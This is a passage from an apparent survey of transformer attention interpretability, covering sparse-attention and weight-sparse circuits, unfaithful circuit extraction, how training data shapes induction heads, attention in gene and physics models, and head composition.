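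These features come from cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLPs with sparse features that can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that the transcoders can turn a computation with many steps into a sum of short ones while matching the output. The five heads are easier to verify than the features because researchers can ablate the heads directly.

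A sparsity penalty can also move complexity to parts of the model that it doesn't measure. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to make MLP neurons more readable by having strongly active neurons suppress the others. More neurons came to represent a single concept each, but the suppressed neurons still carried a mixture of features at low strength, which layer normalisation could amplify again. In a model with sparse attention, each remaining edge might similarly carry more information, or the MLPs might do more of the computation, and counting edges would not detect either change.

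### Making the weights sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept, until only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron or attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value vector) can read from and write to only a few places.

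They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still make it well with everything else frozen at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer non-zero weights than circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

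The circuit for quotation marks has only nine edges. An early MLP creates one signal that is positive on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, with a constant query. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This circuit explains the attention pattern in terms of the model's weights, which sparse attention alone does not do.

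Sparse weights don't have to produce sparse attention. In one model with sparse weights, a head attends almost equally to every token and averages a signal for opening brackets. A second head uses this average to determine whether to close one list or two. The first head's heat map looks uninformative even though the computation is simple, as in Wen and colleagues' analysis of bracket matching.

The explanation also predicts that the model will mistakenly treat a long nested list as flat, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists cause this error in the complete sparse model, and found that they also cause it in dense models of similar ability.

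#### Descriptions of single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a small program that recognises such places. They then restored the weight only where the program applied:

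recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − original loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" reduces the increase to 0.0001, a recovery of 0.9. A description passed only if its recovery was at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. The program also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens.

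The abstract says that 12 to 31 percent of a sparse model's non-zero weights have such a description. The detailed results give different figures, depending on how strict the test on new text is:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
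| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The advantage of sparse models is therefore better established than any particular percentage. The weights in these samples came from MLPs, so the result provides little evidence about attention. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most depend only on whether particular tokens are present.

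### When a small circuit misdescribes the sparse model

Even if a sparse model has simple circuits, researchers can identify the wrong ones. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. He then looked for cases where a circuit did well on its task without matching the model it came from.

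One circuit chose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the complete model, the relevant head attended strongly from the last token to the name, but in the extracted circuit it attended equally to every token. The search had discarded all the head's queries and keys and kept only value channels that were strongly active on names, so averaging those values over the sentence was enough to choose the pronoun. Someone who read only the circuit would have missed the complete model's attention to the name.

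Drori also searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found one that was right more than 95 percent of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. In a third test, the pronoun had to match the first of two people, who always had different genders in the examples used for the search. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They apparently predicted the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's.

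Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. He also replaced discarded activity with zero. Gao and colleagues replaced it with averages, which he thinks may give more faithful circuits. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet stricter standards, under which parts outside the circuit could take any value they normally have without changing the result. A reply to Drori's post suggests removing random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the discarded parts, because a search that removes them all at once can choose parts whose effects cancel.

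### Whether sparsifying reveals or replaces the original structure

The main objection to sparse post-training is that it may change how the model computes its answers. Researchers then couldn't use a readable head in the sparse GPT-2 to explain the original. The computation could change even if the two models make similar predictions, since models can match brackets equally well with very different attention patterns.

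Draye and colleagues accept much of this, writing that they did not aim to preserve the original circuits and that the penalty is expected to cause differences. On the tasks with names and years, 40 to 50 percent of the 20 most important heads were the same in the original and sparse GPT-2. Chance overlap would be about 14 percent, since the model has 144 heads, so some of the original organisation probably survives. Individual edges matched much less closely. Each sparse head's open edges had a 5 to 10 percent overlap with the same number of the strongest edges in the original head, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads.

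These figures suggest, though not conclusively, that the sparse model replaces the original attention patterns. The strongest edges in an ordinary head often go to the first token and contribute little, so the sparse model could keep the useful edges and still score badly on this measure. Ranking the original edges by their effect on the output would be fairer.

The most direct test would be to intervene on the original GPT-2 using a rule found in the sparse model. For "The opposite of 'large' is", researchers could block attention from the last token to "large" in the same five heads of the original. If the sparse model reveals the original mechanism, blocking these five edges should lower the probability of "small" much more than blocking five comparable edges elsewhere. Keeping only these edges would test whether they are also sufficient. More than forty heads are involved in the original,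 so the five may be only part of the mechanism.

Comparing the sparse model with the original trained for the same number of steps without a penalty would show how much of the change in circuits comes from the penalty. Repeating the sparse training several times from the same original would show whether the result depends on chance. If different runs kept different edges, each sparse model would be only one of several possible simplifications.

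Gao and colleagues have some evidence of this kind for sparse weights. For example, they predicted the mistake on long lists from a sparse circuit and then found it in dense models. This suggests that the dense models also average over the text, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal vectors before every attention layer and MLP. The training rewarded the pair for predicting well even when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon,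 had a weaker effect. Both tests show that the dense model uses a corresponding signal, though it may compute that signal differently. The researchers chose the two signals by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

### Using the sparse model instead

The objection matters less if people use the sparse model in place of the original, because then the sparse model is the one they need to understand. Whether this is practical depends on the cost.

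| | Sparse attention | Sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| What training removes | Links between tokens | Entries in the weight matrices |
| Starting point | An existing model | Usually a new model |
| What can stay complicated | The reasons an edge opens, and the MLPs | The attention pattern |
| Scale reached | 7 billion parameters | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Cost | One to two weeks on one GPU | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model |

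Replacing a large model with a sparse-weight version is unrealistic. Modern chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and weights scattered among zeros don't fit that design. Gao and colleagues expect this disadvantage to remain even with specialised hardware. They hope instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, or to train bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception. A post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside the researchers accept in return for clean circuits. Each of their published circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret.

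Sparse attention is a more plausible replacement. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on a single H100, and the predictions became only slightly worse. The main uncertainty is text length, because the circuit analyses used sequences far shorter than the documents and conversations that current models handle. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on contexts of up to 8,192 tokens and left about 0.4 percent of its edges open. It found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for a dense version trained on the same data. The test measured performance, so it is still unknown whether the remaining edges are as easy to follow at that length as in a sentence.

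## How the training data and its domain affect readability

Suppose someone replaced each distinct token in a training set with its own arbitrary symbol. A model trained on the result would face the same prediction problem, so it would learn the same kinds of attention pattern. But a head that had linked "Spain" to "Madrid" would now link one meaningless symbol to another, and a researcher who didn't know the original tokens would struggle to find its rule. An induction head would still be readable, because matching a token with an earlier copy only requires knowing whether two symbols are the same.

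The statistics of the training data determine which attention patterns are worth learning, and the subject matter determines whether a person can recognise the learned patterns. Most of the controlled evidence is about the statistics.

### Which data produce copying heads

Copying from earlier text is only useful if the text repeats itself. Early evidence that this matters came from models' behaviour rather than from their attention heads. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022) trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight labelled characters, then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, it could instead copy the right label,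 because the ninth character had already appeared three times. A different character also appeared three times, as a distractor.

The copying test used two characters the model had never seen, randomly labeled 0 and 1, so guessing would be right half the time. The memory test used familiar characters whose labels did not appear in the sequence, so guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

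| Change to the training data | Copying | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Better | Worse |
| More classes of character, each one rarer | Better | Worse |
| More variation within each class | Usually better | Worse |
| A few classes much more common than the rest | Worse | Better for common classes, still at chance for rare ones |

Most models were good at only one of the two. Models were good at both only when their training data roughly followed Zipf's law, where the second most common class appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn to copy when trained on any of these data.

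#### Watching the pattern form

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, looked at the attention patterns themselves. Their two-layer attention-only transformers read sequences of two or three symbols in which each symbol's probability depended on the one before. The researchers drew new probabilities for every sequence, so there was nothing to memorise and the model had to estimate them from the sequence in front of it. With *k* symbols, a good estimate of the probability that *b* follows *a* is:

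(times *b* has followed *a* + 1) / (times any symbol has followed *a* + *k*)

For example, if there are two symbols and *b* has followed *a* three times out of four, the estimate is 4/6, or about 0.67.

Attention was uniform at the start of training. The models first learned to predict each symbol by how often it appeared in the sequence, then quickly switched to using pairs of symbols. By the end, attention followed two rules that are easy to state. Tokens in the first layer attended to the previous token, and the last token in the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier copies of it.

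Learning to count single symbols seems to have delayed learning to use pairs, which is the better solution. Models learned to use pairs sooner when they were trained on data where counting single symbols didn't help. During training, the first layer also came to attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only attending one position back is useful. Someone who inspected a partly trained model could have described this pattern accurately and still misunderstood what the head would learn to do.

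#### How much repetition is enough

Nobody designs ordinary text to reward copying, yet language models trained on it develop induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition this takes. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of English web pages and controlled two quantities:

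- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context.
- Reliability is the probability that such a token has the same successor as before.

They trained 60 two-layer models with different combinations and gave each model the prefix score of its best head, measured on repeated random tokens. The models fell on either side of a clear boundary. According to a curve fitted to the results, the best head reaches a score of 0.5 when

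reliability ≈ 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than the number of repeats. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.3, but not when the values were swapped, even though 3 percent of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. With a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies would predict the wrong token nine times out of ten.

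Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages, drawn from real web text, that contained a repeated pair. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but did not significantly affect when they appeared. No induction heads formed when only 30 percent of passages contained a repeated pair, or when the model processed 16 tokens or fewer at a time.

The timing depended instead on the number of passages in each training step, *B*, and their length in tokens, *C*:

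training steps before induction heads appear ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

At 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

These experiments also qualify the earlier result about word frequencies. Aoyama and colleagues compared Zipfian, bell-shaped and uniform token frequencies and found that the shape mattered only near the boundary. There, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in data that were Zipfian and also grouped tokens into categories. Chan and colleagues studied a choice between copying and memorising, where frequencies could matter more because they affect how easy it is to memorise.

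#### Repetition speeds learning but allows shortcuts

Repetition can also affect how long a model takes to find the right tokens. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find one relevant token among *T*. If the vectors have length *d* and the relevant token appears *B* times, the initial plateau in the loss lasts for a time roughly proportional to:

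√d × T / B

Attention starts out uniform, so a token that appears four times begins with four times the total weight of one that appears once, which gives training a stronger signal. Repeating the relevant token four times therefore helps training about as much as cutting the text to a quarter of its length.

The researchers then trained small transformers on a recall task, where the model reads a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys and must give that key's value. Repeating the requested key within a list made this ability appear up to four times sooner. Using a few keys more often across the dataset made it appear up to twice as soon. Both figures come from tests on lists without repetition.

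Too much repetition made models worse on those tests. If the requested key always appears several times, the model can output the most common value in the list. This works on the training data without matching keys, so a model that relies on it doesn't need an induction head.

Longer contexts delayed learning in this task, but Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer training steps when passages were longer. The results probably differ because a longer passage of ordinary text contains more repeats and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step, while a longer list of pairs mainly adds distractors.

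### How heads specialise in kinds of text

Real training data mix prose, code, tables and other material, and attention heads can specialise in some of these. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* tracks how this specialisation develops in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text that includes code.

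#### What the coefficient measures

The refined local learning coefficient estimates how precisely a head's weights have to be set for the model to keep its performance. Imagine keeping all the other weights fixed and collecting every nearby setting of this head's weights that raises the loss by less than a small amount ε. These settings fill some volume. Now halve ε and see how much the volume shrinks:

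coefficient = −log₂ [volume(ε/2) / volume(ε)], for very small ε

The coefficient is 2 if the volume shrinks to a quarter, and 10 if it shrinks to about a thousandth. It is the number of extra bits needed to find weights whose loss is twice as close to the best loss.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. The researchers instead make many small random changes to the head's weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and measure the average rise in loss. They can use the loss on all kinds of text or on one kind, such as code. The true values are unknown, so they trust the ranking of heads more than the estimates.

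#### Rules and lists

Heads of the same type had similar coefficients throughout training, and automatically clustering the curves recovered the types that the researchers had assigned by studying the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that follow a short rule, such as induction or matching brackets, tended to have low coefficients. Heads that memorise many common phrases, such as "prevent … from" and "keep … safe", had the highest coefficients, which tended to rise with the number of phrases memorised.

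The coefficient roughly measures how long a full description of a head would be. A head that stores hundreds of phrases may be readable one phrase at a time, but no short description predicts where it will attend. However, a low coefficient doesn't guarantee a readable rule. A head that contributes nothing would also have a low coefficient, because changing its weights would not affect the loss.

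When the researchers measured the loss on code from GitHub, the coefficients of the induction heads rose relative to those of the phrase heads. Code often repeats variable names and syntax but contains fewer of the phrases found in news articles. The model's two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text but clearly different ones on code. To check this difference, the researchers ablated each head and looked at the predictions that got worse the most. More of these predictions involved punctuation and special characters when the ablated head was the one with the higher coefficient on code. The rule "copies what followed last time" correctly describes both heads but leaves out this difference.

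The evidence doesn't show that code in the training data caused the specialisation, because the researchers tested one trained model on different kinds of text rather than comparing models trained with and without code. Aoyama and colleagues did make that kind of comparison for repetition, so their causal claim is stronger.

#### How much a label covers

The same study shows that a head's label can describe only a small part of what the head does. After ablating a head, the researchers took the 1,000 predictions that worsened most and checked automatically whether each fitted one of four descriptions: induction, matching pairs, phrases with gaps, or unbroken phrases. Matching pairs included brackets, quotation marks and constructions such as "neither … nor".

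Matching pairs accounted for 98 percent of these predictions for one second-layer head, 43 percent for another head with the same label, and 23 percent for a first-layer head. Each head received the label that covered the largest share of its cases, even if that share was less than half. The researchers report that by the end of training the four descriptions together cover almost all the cases for every head, sometimes after checking by hand. But a case involving a phrase can count as explained because the phrase is on a long list, even if no general rule predicts it.

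### Checking attention against outside knowledge

People who read English can often tell why a head might link two words. They have no such intuition about genes or electrons, so they need an independent record of which elements are related. For a protein, this could be laboratory measurements of which amino acids lie close together in the folded molecule. For a photograph, it could be outlines that people have drawn around the objects.

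Agreement between attention and a record of protein contacts or objects in photographs means little without a baseline. Amino acids next to each other in a protein's chain are always close together, so a head that only attends to neighbouring amino acids would match many of the measured pairs. A head that attends to the middle of every photograph would overlap with many objects, because photographers tend to put them there. A useful test measures whether attention matches the record better than these simple rules do.

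#### Genes that vary together

The baseline is especially important for single-cell models, which learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Biologists would like attention between two genes to show that one regulates the other. But two genes can also be active in the same cells because a third gene controls both, or because both are typical of the same cell type. This weaker relation is called co-expression, and a simple correlation can detect it.

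*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines attention in two such models, scGPT and Geneformer. For scGPT, it uses the attention between genes from every head in every layer to score possible regulatory links. The data include human tissue and CRISPR experiments in which biologists altered the activity of chosen genes and recorded which other genes changed. Such experiments give direct evidence about cause. The paper concludes that attention reflects co-expression and adds no regulatory signal of its own.

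A model could hold regulatory knowledge somewhere other than in attention, so *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) is a useful comparison. It studies features of the residual stream in the same two families of model. Depending on the model, 29 to 59 percent of the features matched known biological categories, and features that were active together formed 141 groups. But the models scored only 6.2 percent for perturbation specificity, the paper's test of whether features capture the effects of altering particular genes. Using data from several tissues did not remove the problem, so the paper attributes it to the models rather than to a narrow sample.

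The two studies suggest that these attention patterns are hard to interpret as gene regulation partly because the models have learned little about it. A model trained on measurements of undisturbed cells learns which genes vary together, and it can often predict one gene from another without learning which controls which. The autoencoder study therefore recommends training objectives that include the effects of altering genes.

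#### Electrons on a grid

The physics study *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (Zhang and von Delft, 2025) applied almost the same model to data with a known rule and to data without one. It simulated the Hubbard model, a standard description of electrons that move on a grid and repel one another. Each snapshot from the simulation is an 8 × 8 grid where every site is empty or holds a spin-up electron, a spin-down electron, or both. A transformer with two attention layers and one head per layer had to identify which of nine combinations of temperature and electron density each snapshot came from.

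The model was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Versions with a fixed attention pattern did worse, so learned attention helped. But Zhang and von Delft found the attention maps hard to understand. Attention was spread over many sites and was generally stronger between nearby ones.

Other snapshots were artificial and followed a known rule. The left four columns were random, and the right four were copies of them in a different order, which the model had to identify. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, and in most of the attention maps each site attended mainly to its copy in the other half of the same row. A few rows also showed attention to irrelevant sites.

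Zhang and von Delft suggest that the electron maps are diffuse because the physical correlations involve many sites at once. That is plausible, but other things also differed between the two experiments:

| | Copied columns | Simulated electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 70,000 | 9,000 |
| Built-in preference for nearby sites | No | Yes |
| What the map shows | Attention in the first layer | Attention combined across both layers |

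The built-in preference may have produced the diffuse maps. As printed, the formulas apply a softmax to the scores, multiply the weights by a factor that falls with distance, and apply a second softmax. The inputs to the second softmax all lie between 0 and 1, so no site can receive more than *e* ≈ 2.72 times the weight of any other. Among 64 sites, the largest possible weight is 2.72 / (2.72 + 63), or about 0.04. If the code follows these formulas, the model could not have produced a sharp pattern in either layer, regardless of the physics.

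Other parts of the model were easier to interpret. Zhang and von Delft averaged the vectors for each kind of site and applied the value weights. In the first layer, this widened the angle between the vectors for spin up and spin down from 82 to 157 degrees, which fits a known symmetry of the system in which the two spins are mirror images. Physical knowledge therefore helped them interpret what the head moves, although they could not say much about where it attends.

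### How tokenisation creates and hides patterns

How a tokenizer splits the data affects which attention patterns are possible. If it splits a rare surname into three pieces, then each time the name recurs, the first piece reliably predicts the second, and the second predicts the third. A tokenizer that kept the name whole would produce no repeated pairs inside it. Aoyama and colleagues point out that splitting words this way increases the number of repeated pairs in natural text, and that whole-word tokens might give different results. Some of the pressure to form induction heads may therefore come from the tokenizer.

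Splitting text into tokens can also create a task for an attention head, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one head joins the two pieces of a year.

In other domains, the order of the tokens can be misleading. Zhang and von Delft read their grid row by row, so the site directly below another comes eight tokens later. In an ordinary heat map, attention to the site below would appear as a faint line eight positions from the main diagonal. They drew the attention from each site as a small 8 × 8 grid, where the same pattern would be obvious. The flattened order was also difficult for the model, so they added the preference for nearby sites.

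Single-cell data have no natural order. The autoencoder study sorted the genes for scGPT from most to least active and kept at most 1,200 of them, from a vocabulary of about 60,700. Neighbouring tokens are therefore genes with similar activity in that cell, and they may be far apart in the order for another cell. Attending to the previous token would mean something quite different here from what it means in a sentence. The cut-off can also hide a regulator's relations to other genes, because a weakly active regulator may be left out of the sequence, and then no head can attend to it.

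Geneformer represents a gene's activity by rank, so if the activity doubles without changing the rank, the model's input stays the same. scGPT receives the activity values themselves. The autoencoder study found little regulatory knowledge in either model, which suggests that the loss of exact values is not the main reason Geneformer has so little.

### How to isolate the effect of the domain

Comparing a language model with a gene model cannot show whether attention patterns are harder to read over genes than over words, because the models also differ in size, tokenisation, and the amount and repetitiveness of their training data. For a cleaner test based on the thought experiment with arbitrary symbols, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and ask two groups of people to describe the same random sample of its heads. One group would see the words, and the other would see a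 fixed symbol in place of each word. Both groups would be reading the same attention patterns, so any difference in their success would come from recognising the subject matter.

The descriptions would have to predict attention on new passages better than simple rules such as "attends to the previous token". The sample should include only heads whose attention pattern affects the model's output, since there may be nothing useful to describe in the others.

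A second experiment could vary the data's structure while holding the subject matter fixed. For the physics model, researchers could start with snapshots where each site depends on one other site, then make it depend on two, four or eight, keeping the number of snapshots, the attention formula and the kind of map the same. If the maps became harder to read as each site depended on more of the others, this would support Zhang and von Delft's explanation. If the maps were diffuse from the start, the attention formula would be the more likely cause.

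## How depth changes what attention patterns show

Copying helps a model predict repetitive text, but a standard model with one attention layer can't easily copy the way an induction head does. An induction head attends to a token because of what came just before it. In a one-layer model, the attention score between two tokens depends only on those tokens and their positions, so it can't depend on the token before the attended one. A second layer removes this limit because its heads can use the first layer's output.

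### An induction head, step by step

Suppose a two-layer model reads the sequence "X A B C A". The token A appeared earlier and B followed it, so the model should predict B. Two heads can do this together:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the previous one. It writes that token's identity into the residual stream, in directions separate from those that hold the current token's identity. The first token, X, can only attend to itself.
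2. A head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, which is A. It forms its keys from the records that the first head wrote.
3. The query matches the key at B, because the record there contains A.
4. The second head copies the identity of B and so raises its logit.

If a match gives an attention score of 4 and everything else gives 0 (both numbers are invented), the second head's attention from the last A is:

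| Attended token | Record of the previous token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0 | 0.017 |
| A | X | 0 | 0.017 |
| B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The identity of B affects only what the second head copies, not where it attends. The rule works for any tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training.

The second head's heat map shows the useful link from A to B but not the reason for it, and the first head's shows only that each token attends to the previous one. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone who didn't know how the two heads interact would completely misunderstand the first, whose main effect here is to determine where the second attends.

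### Composition through queries, keys and values

Composition means that a head reads what an earlier head wrote. There are three kinds, depending on which of the later head's vectors uses the earlier output:

| Kind | Vector affected | What changes in the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | Query | What the attending token matches |
| K-composition | Key | Which queries the attended token matches |
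| V-composition | Value | What the head moves |

The first two change the attention pattern. Write eᵢ for the token embedding at position *i* and hᵢ for what a first-layer head added there. With W = W_QᵀW_K and leaving out the division by √d, a second-layer attention score is:

(eᵢ + hᵢ)ᵀ W (eⱼ + hⱼ) = eᵢᵀWeⱼ + hᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWhⱼ + hᵢᵀWhⱼ

The term eᵢᵀWeⱼ compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. Q-composition contributes hᵢᵀWeⱼ, K-composition contributes eᵢᵀWhⱼ, and the last term uses both. The induction head above relies on K-composition, where eᵢ represents the current A and hⱼ is the record of A stored at B.

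An induction head can also work through Q-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both versions of the induction head would produce the same heat map, but removing the head that attends to the previous token would break only the version described earlier.

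In V-composition, one head moves information from token 1 to token 2 and a later head moves it from token 2 to token 3, so the pair acts like a single head that attends from token 3 to token 1. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. They often found heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, perhaps because virtual heads already attend two back.

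### How researchers found induction heads

Chris Olah discovered induction heads while he and his colleagues were studying small attention-only models, in work they published in 2021. They measured how strongly the second-layer heads in one model read from each first-layer head, and K-composition with a head that attends to the previous token stood out. The second-layer heads with this K-composition also worked on random tokens repeated three times, and the eigenvalues of their weights suggested that they match identical tokens and copy what they attend to.

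The original diagram suggested that this was the only significant composition in the model. Olah later reported that a software bug had hidden some of the composition. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

In a replication published as a comment on the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research and his colleagues tested how well the simple rules describe such heads. They replaced each head's attention scores in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss from removing the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the first head's contribution. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percent. About a quarter of its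 contribution remained unexplained, even though this is one of the best-understood circuits.

#### The abrupt change in training

Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 language models over the course of training to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

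In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. At a difference of 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

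In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning. Ablations also reduced it in small models with MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main cause. They did not ablate heads in the large models, where most of their evidence was correlational. They also warned that larger models might develop other kinds of composition at the same time as induction heads, and that these could account for more of the improvement.

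Most of these ablations kept the later heads' attention patterns unchanged. This isolates the effect of the information a head moves, but it makes a previous-token head look unimportant, because that head helps an induction head by changing the induction head's pattern. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) separated the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output from their effect through the second layer in a two-layer model. Removing only the direct effect lowered accuracy from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. Earlier in training, the first layer had also helped directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams.

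### Whether induction needs two layers

A one-layer transformer can perform induction only if it is very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove this using sequences of the form:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₖ fₖ ?

Each *f* is a random 0 or 1. One of the *e*s is a question mark and the rest are 0. The last token is also a question mark, so the correct output is the *f* that follows the earlier question mark.

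In a one-layer model, when the last token attends to an *f*, the score can't depend on the *e* before it. The combined contribution of all the *f*s is therefore the same wherever the earlier question mark is. But the correct answer could be any of the *k* random bits, so this contribution has to preserve all of them. The amount of information it can hold is limited by the number of heads times the vector length times the numerical precision, so this product must grow in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and vector length, and its precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the text length.

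The proof assumes that each key depends on one token and its position. Olsson and colleagues relaxed this with "smeared keys", which mix each key with the one before:

new kⱼ = w kⱼ + (1 − w) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own *w* between 0 and 1. With this change, in-context learning developed in one-layer models and appeared earlier in two-layer ones.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, made a more direct comparison. They let each head mix a token's keys and values with those of the previous token. The training sequences consisted of random tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000, and whenever a token recurred in a sequence, the same token followed it as before. A standard one-layer model struggled to learn the task, while a standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with the altered keys and values both learned it perfectly. The altered model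 learned much faster than the two-layer one, with half as many parameters. A standard four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one.

Information from the previous token helps most when it is mixed into the keys. In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) mixed it into the keys, the queries or both in very small one-layer models. Accuracy was 0.949 with only the keys altered, 0.811 with both altered, and below chance with only the queries altered. Altering the query adds information about the token before the attending one, but the task depends on the token before the attended one. The benefit also varies by task. In another version of induction, with randomised offsets, altering both did not help at any depth they tested.

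Smeared keys also make the head easier to explain. In a one-layer attention-only model, if T(i, j) is the entry in the QK table for the tokens at positions *i* and *j*, the score becomes:

w T(i, j) + (1 − w) T(i, j − 1)

A researcher can work out the induction rule from this table and the value of *w*, without tracing another head. The standard two-layer model can produce the same attention pattern, but the researcher would also have to examine the first layer to explain it.

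### Why deeper patterns are harder to read

In later layers, the vector at each position also holds information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. In the first three layers, the largest contribution always came from the token at that position. By the sixth layer, another token contributed more in 18 percent of cases, and in the last two layers this rose to 30 percent.

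Brunner and colleagues found that they could often still identify a vector's original token even when another token had contributed more to it. A head can therefore attend to a position because of its original token, because of information from other positions (as in the Zambia example), or both.

#### Counting the paths

The number of ways that information can reach a head also grows quickly with depth. Consider an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, as in the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied. At each layer, a token's information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the 12 heads. That gives 13 choices per layer, so the number of paths from the embedding to the logits in a model with *L* layers is:

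13^L

With two layers there are 169 paths. One goes directly from the embedding to the logits, 24 pass through one head, and 144 pass through two.

Explaining an attention score is harder, because both the query and the key can depend on earlier layers. For a head in layer *L*, each has 13^(L − 1) possible paths behind it, and any path on one side can combine with any path on the other:

| Layers | Paths to the logits | Terms in one last-layer head's score |
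|---|---|---|
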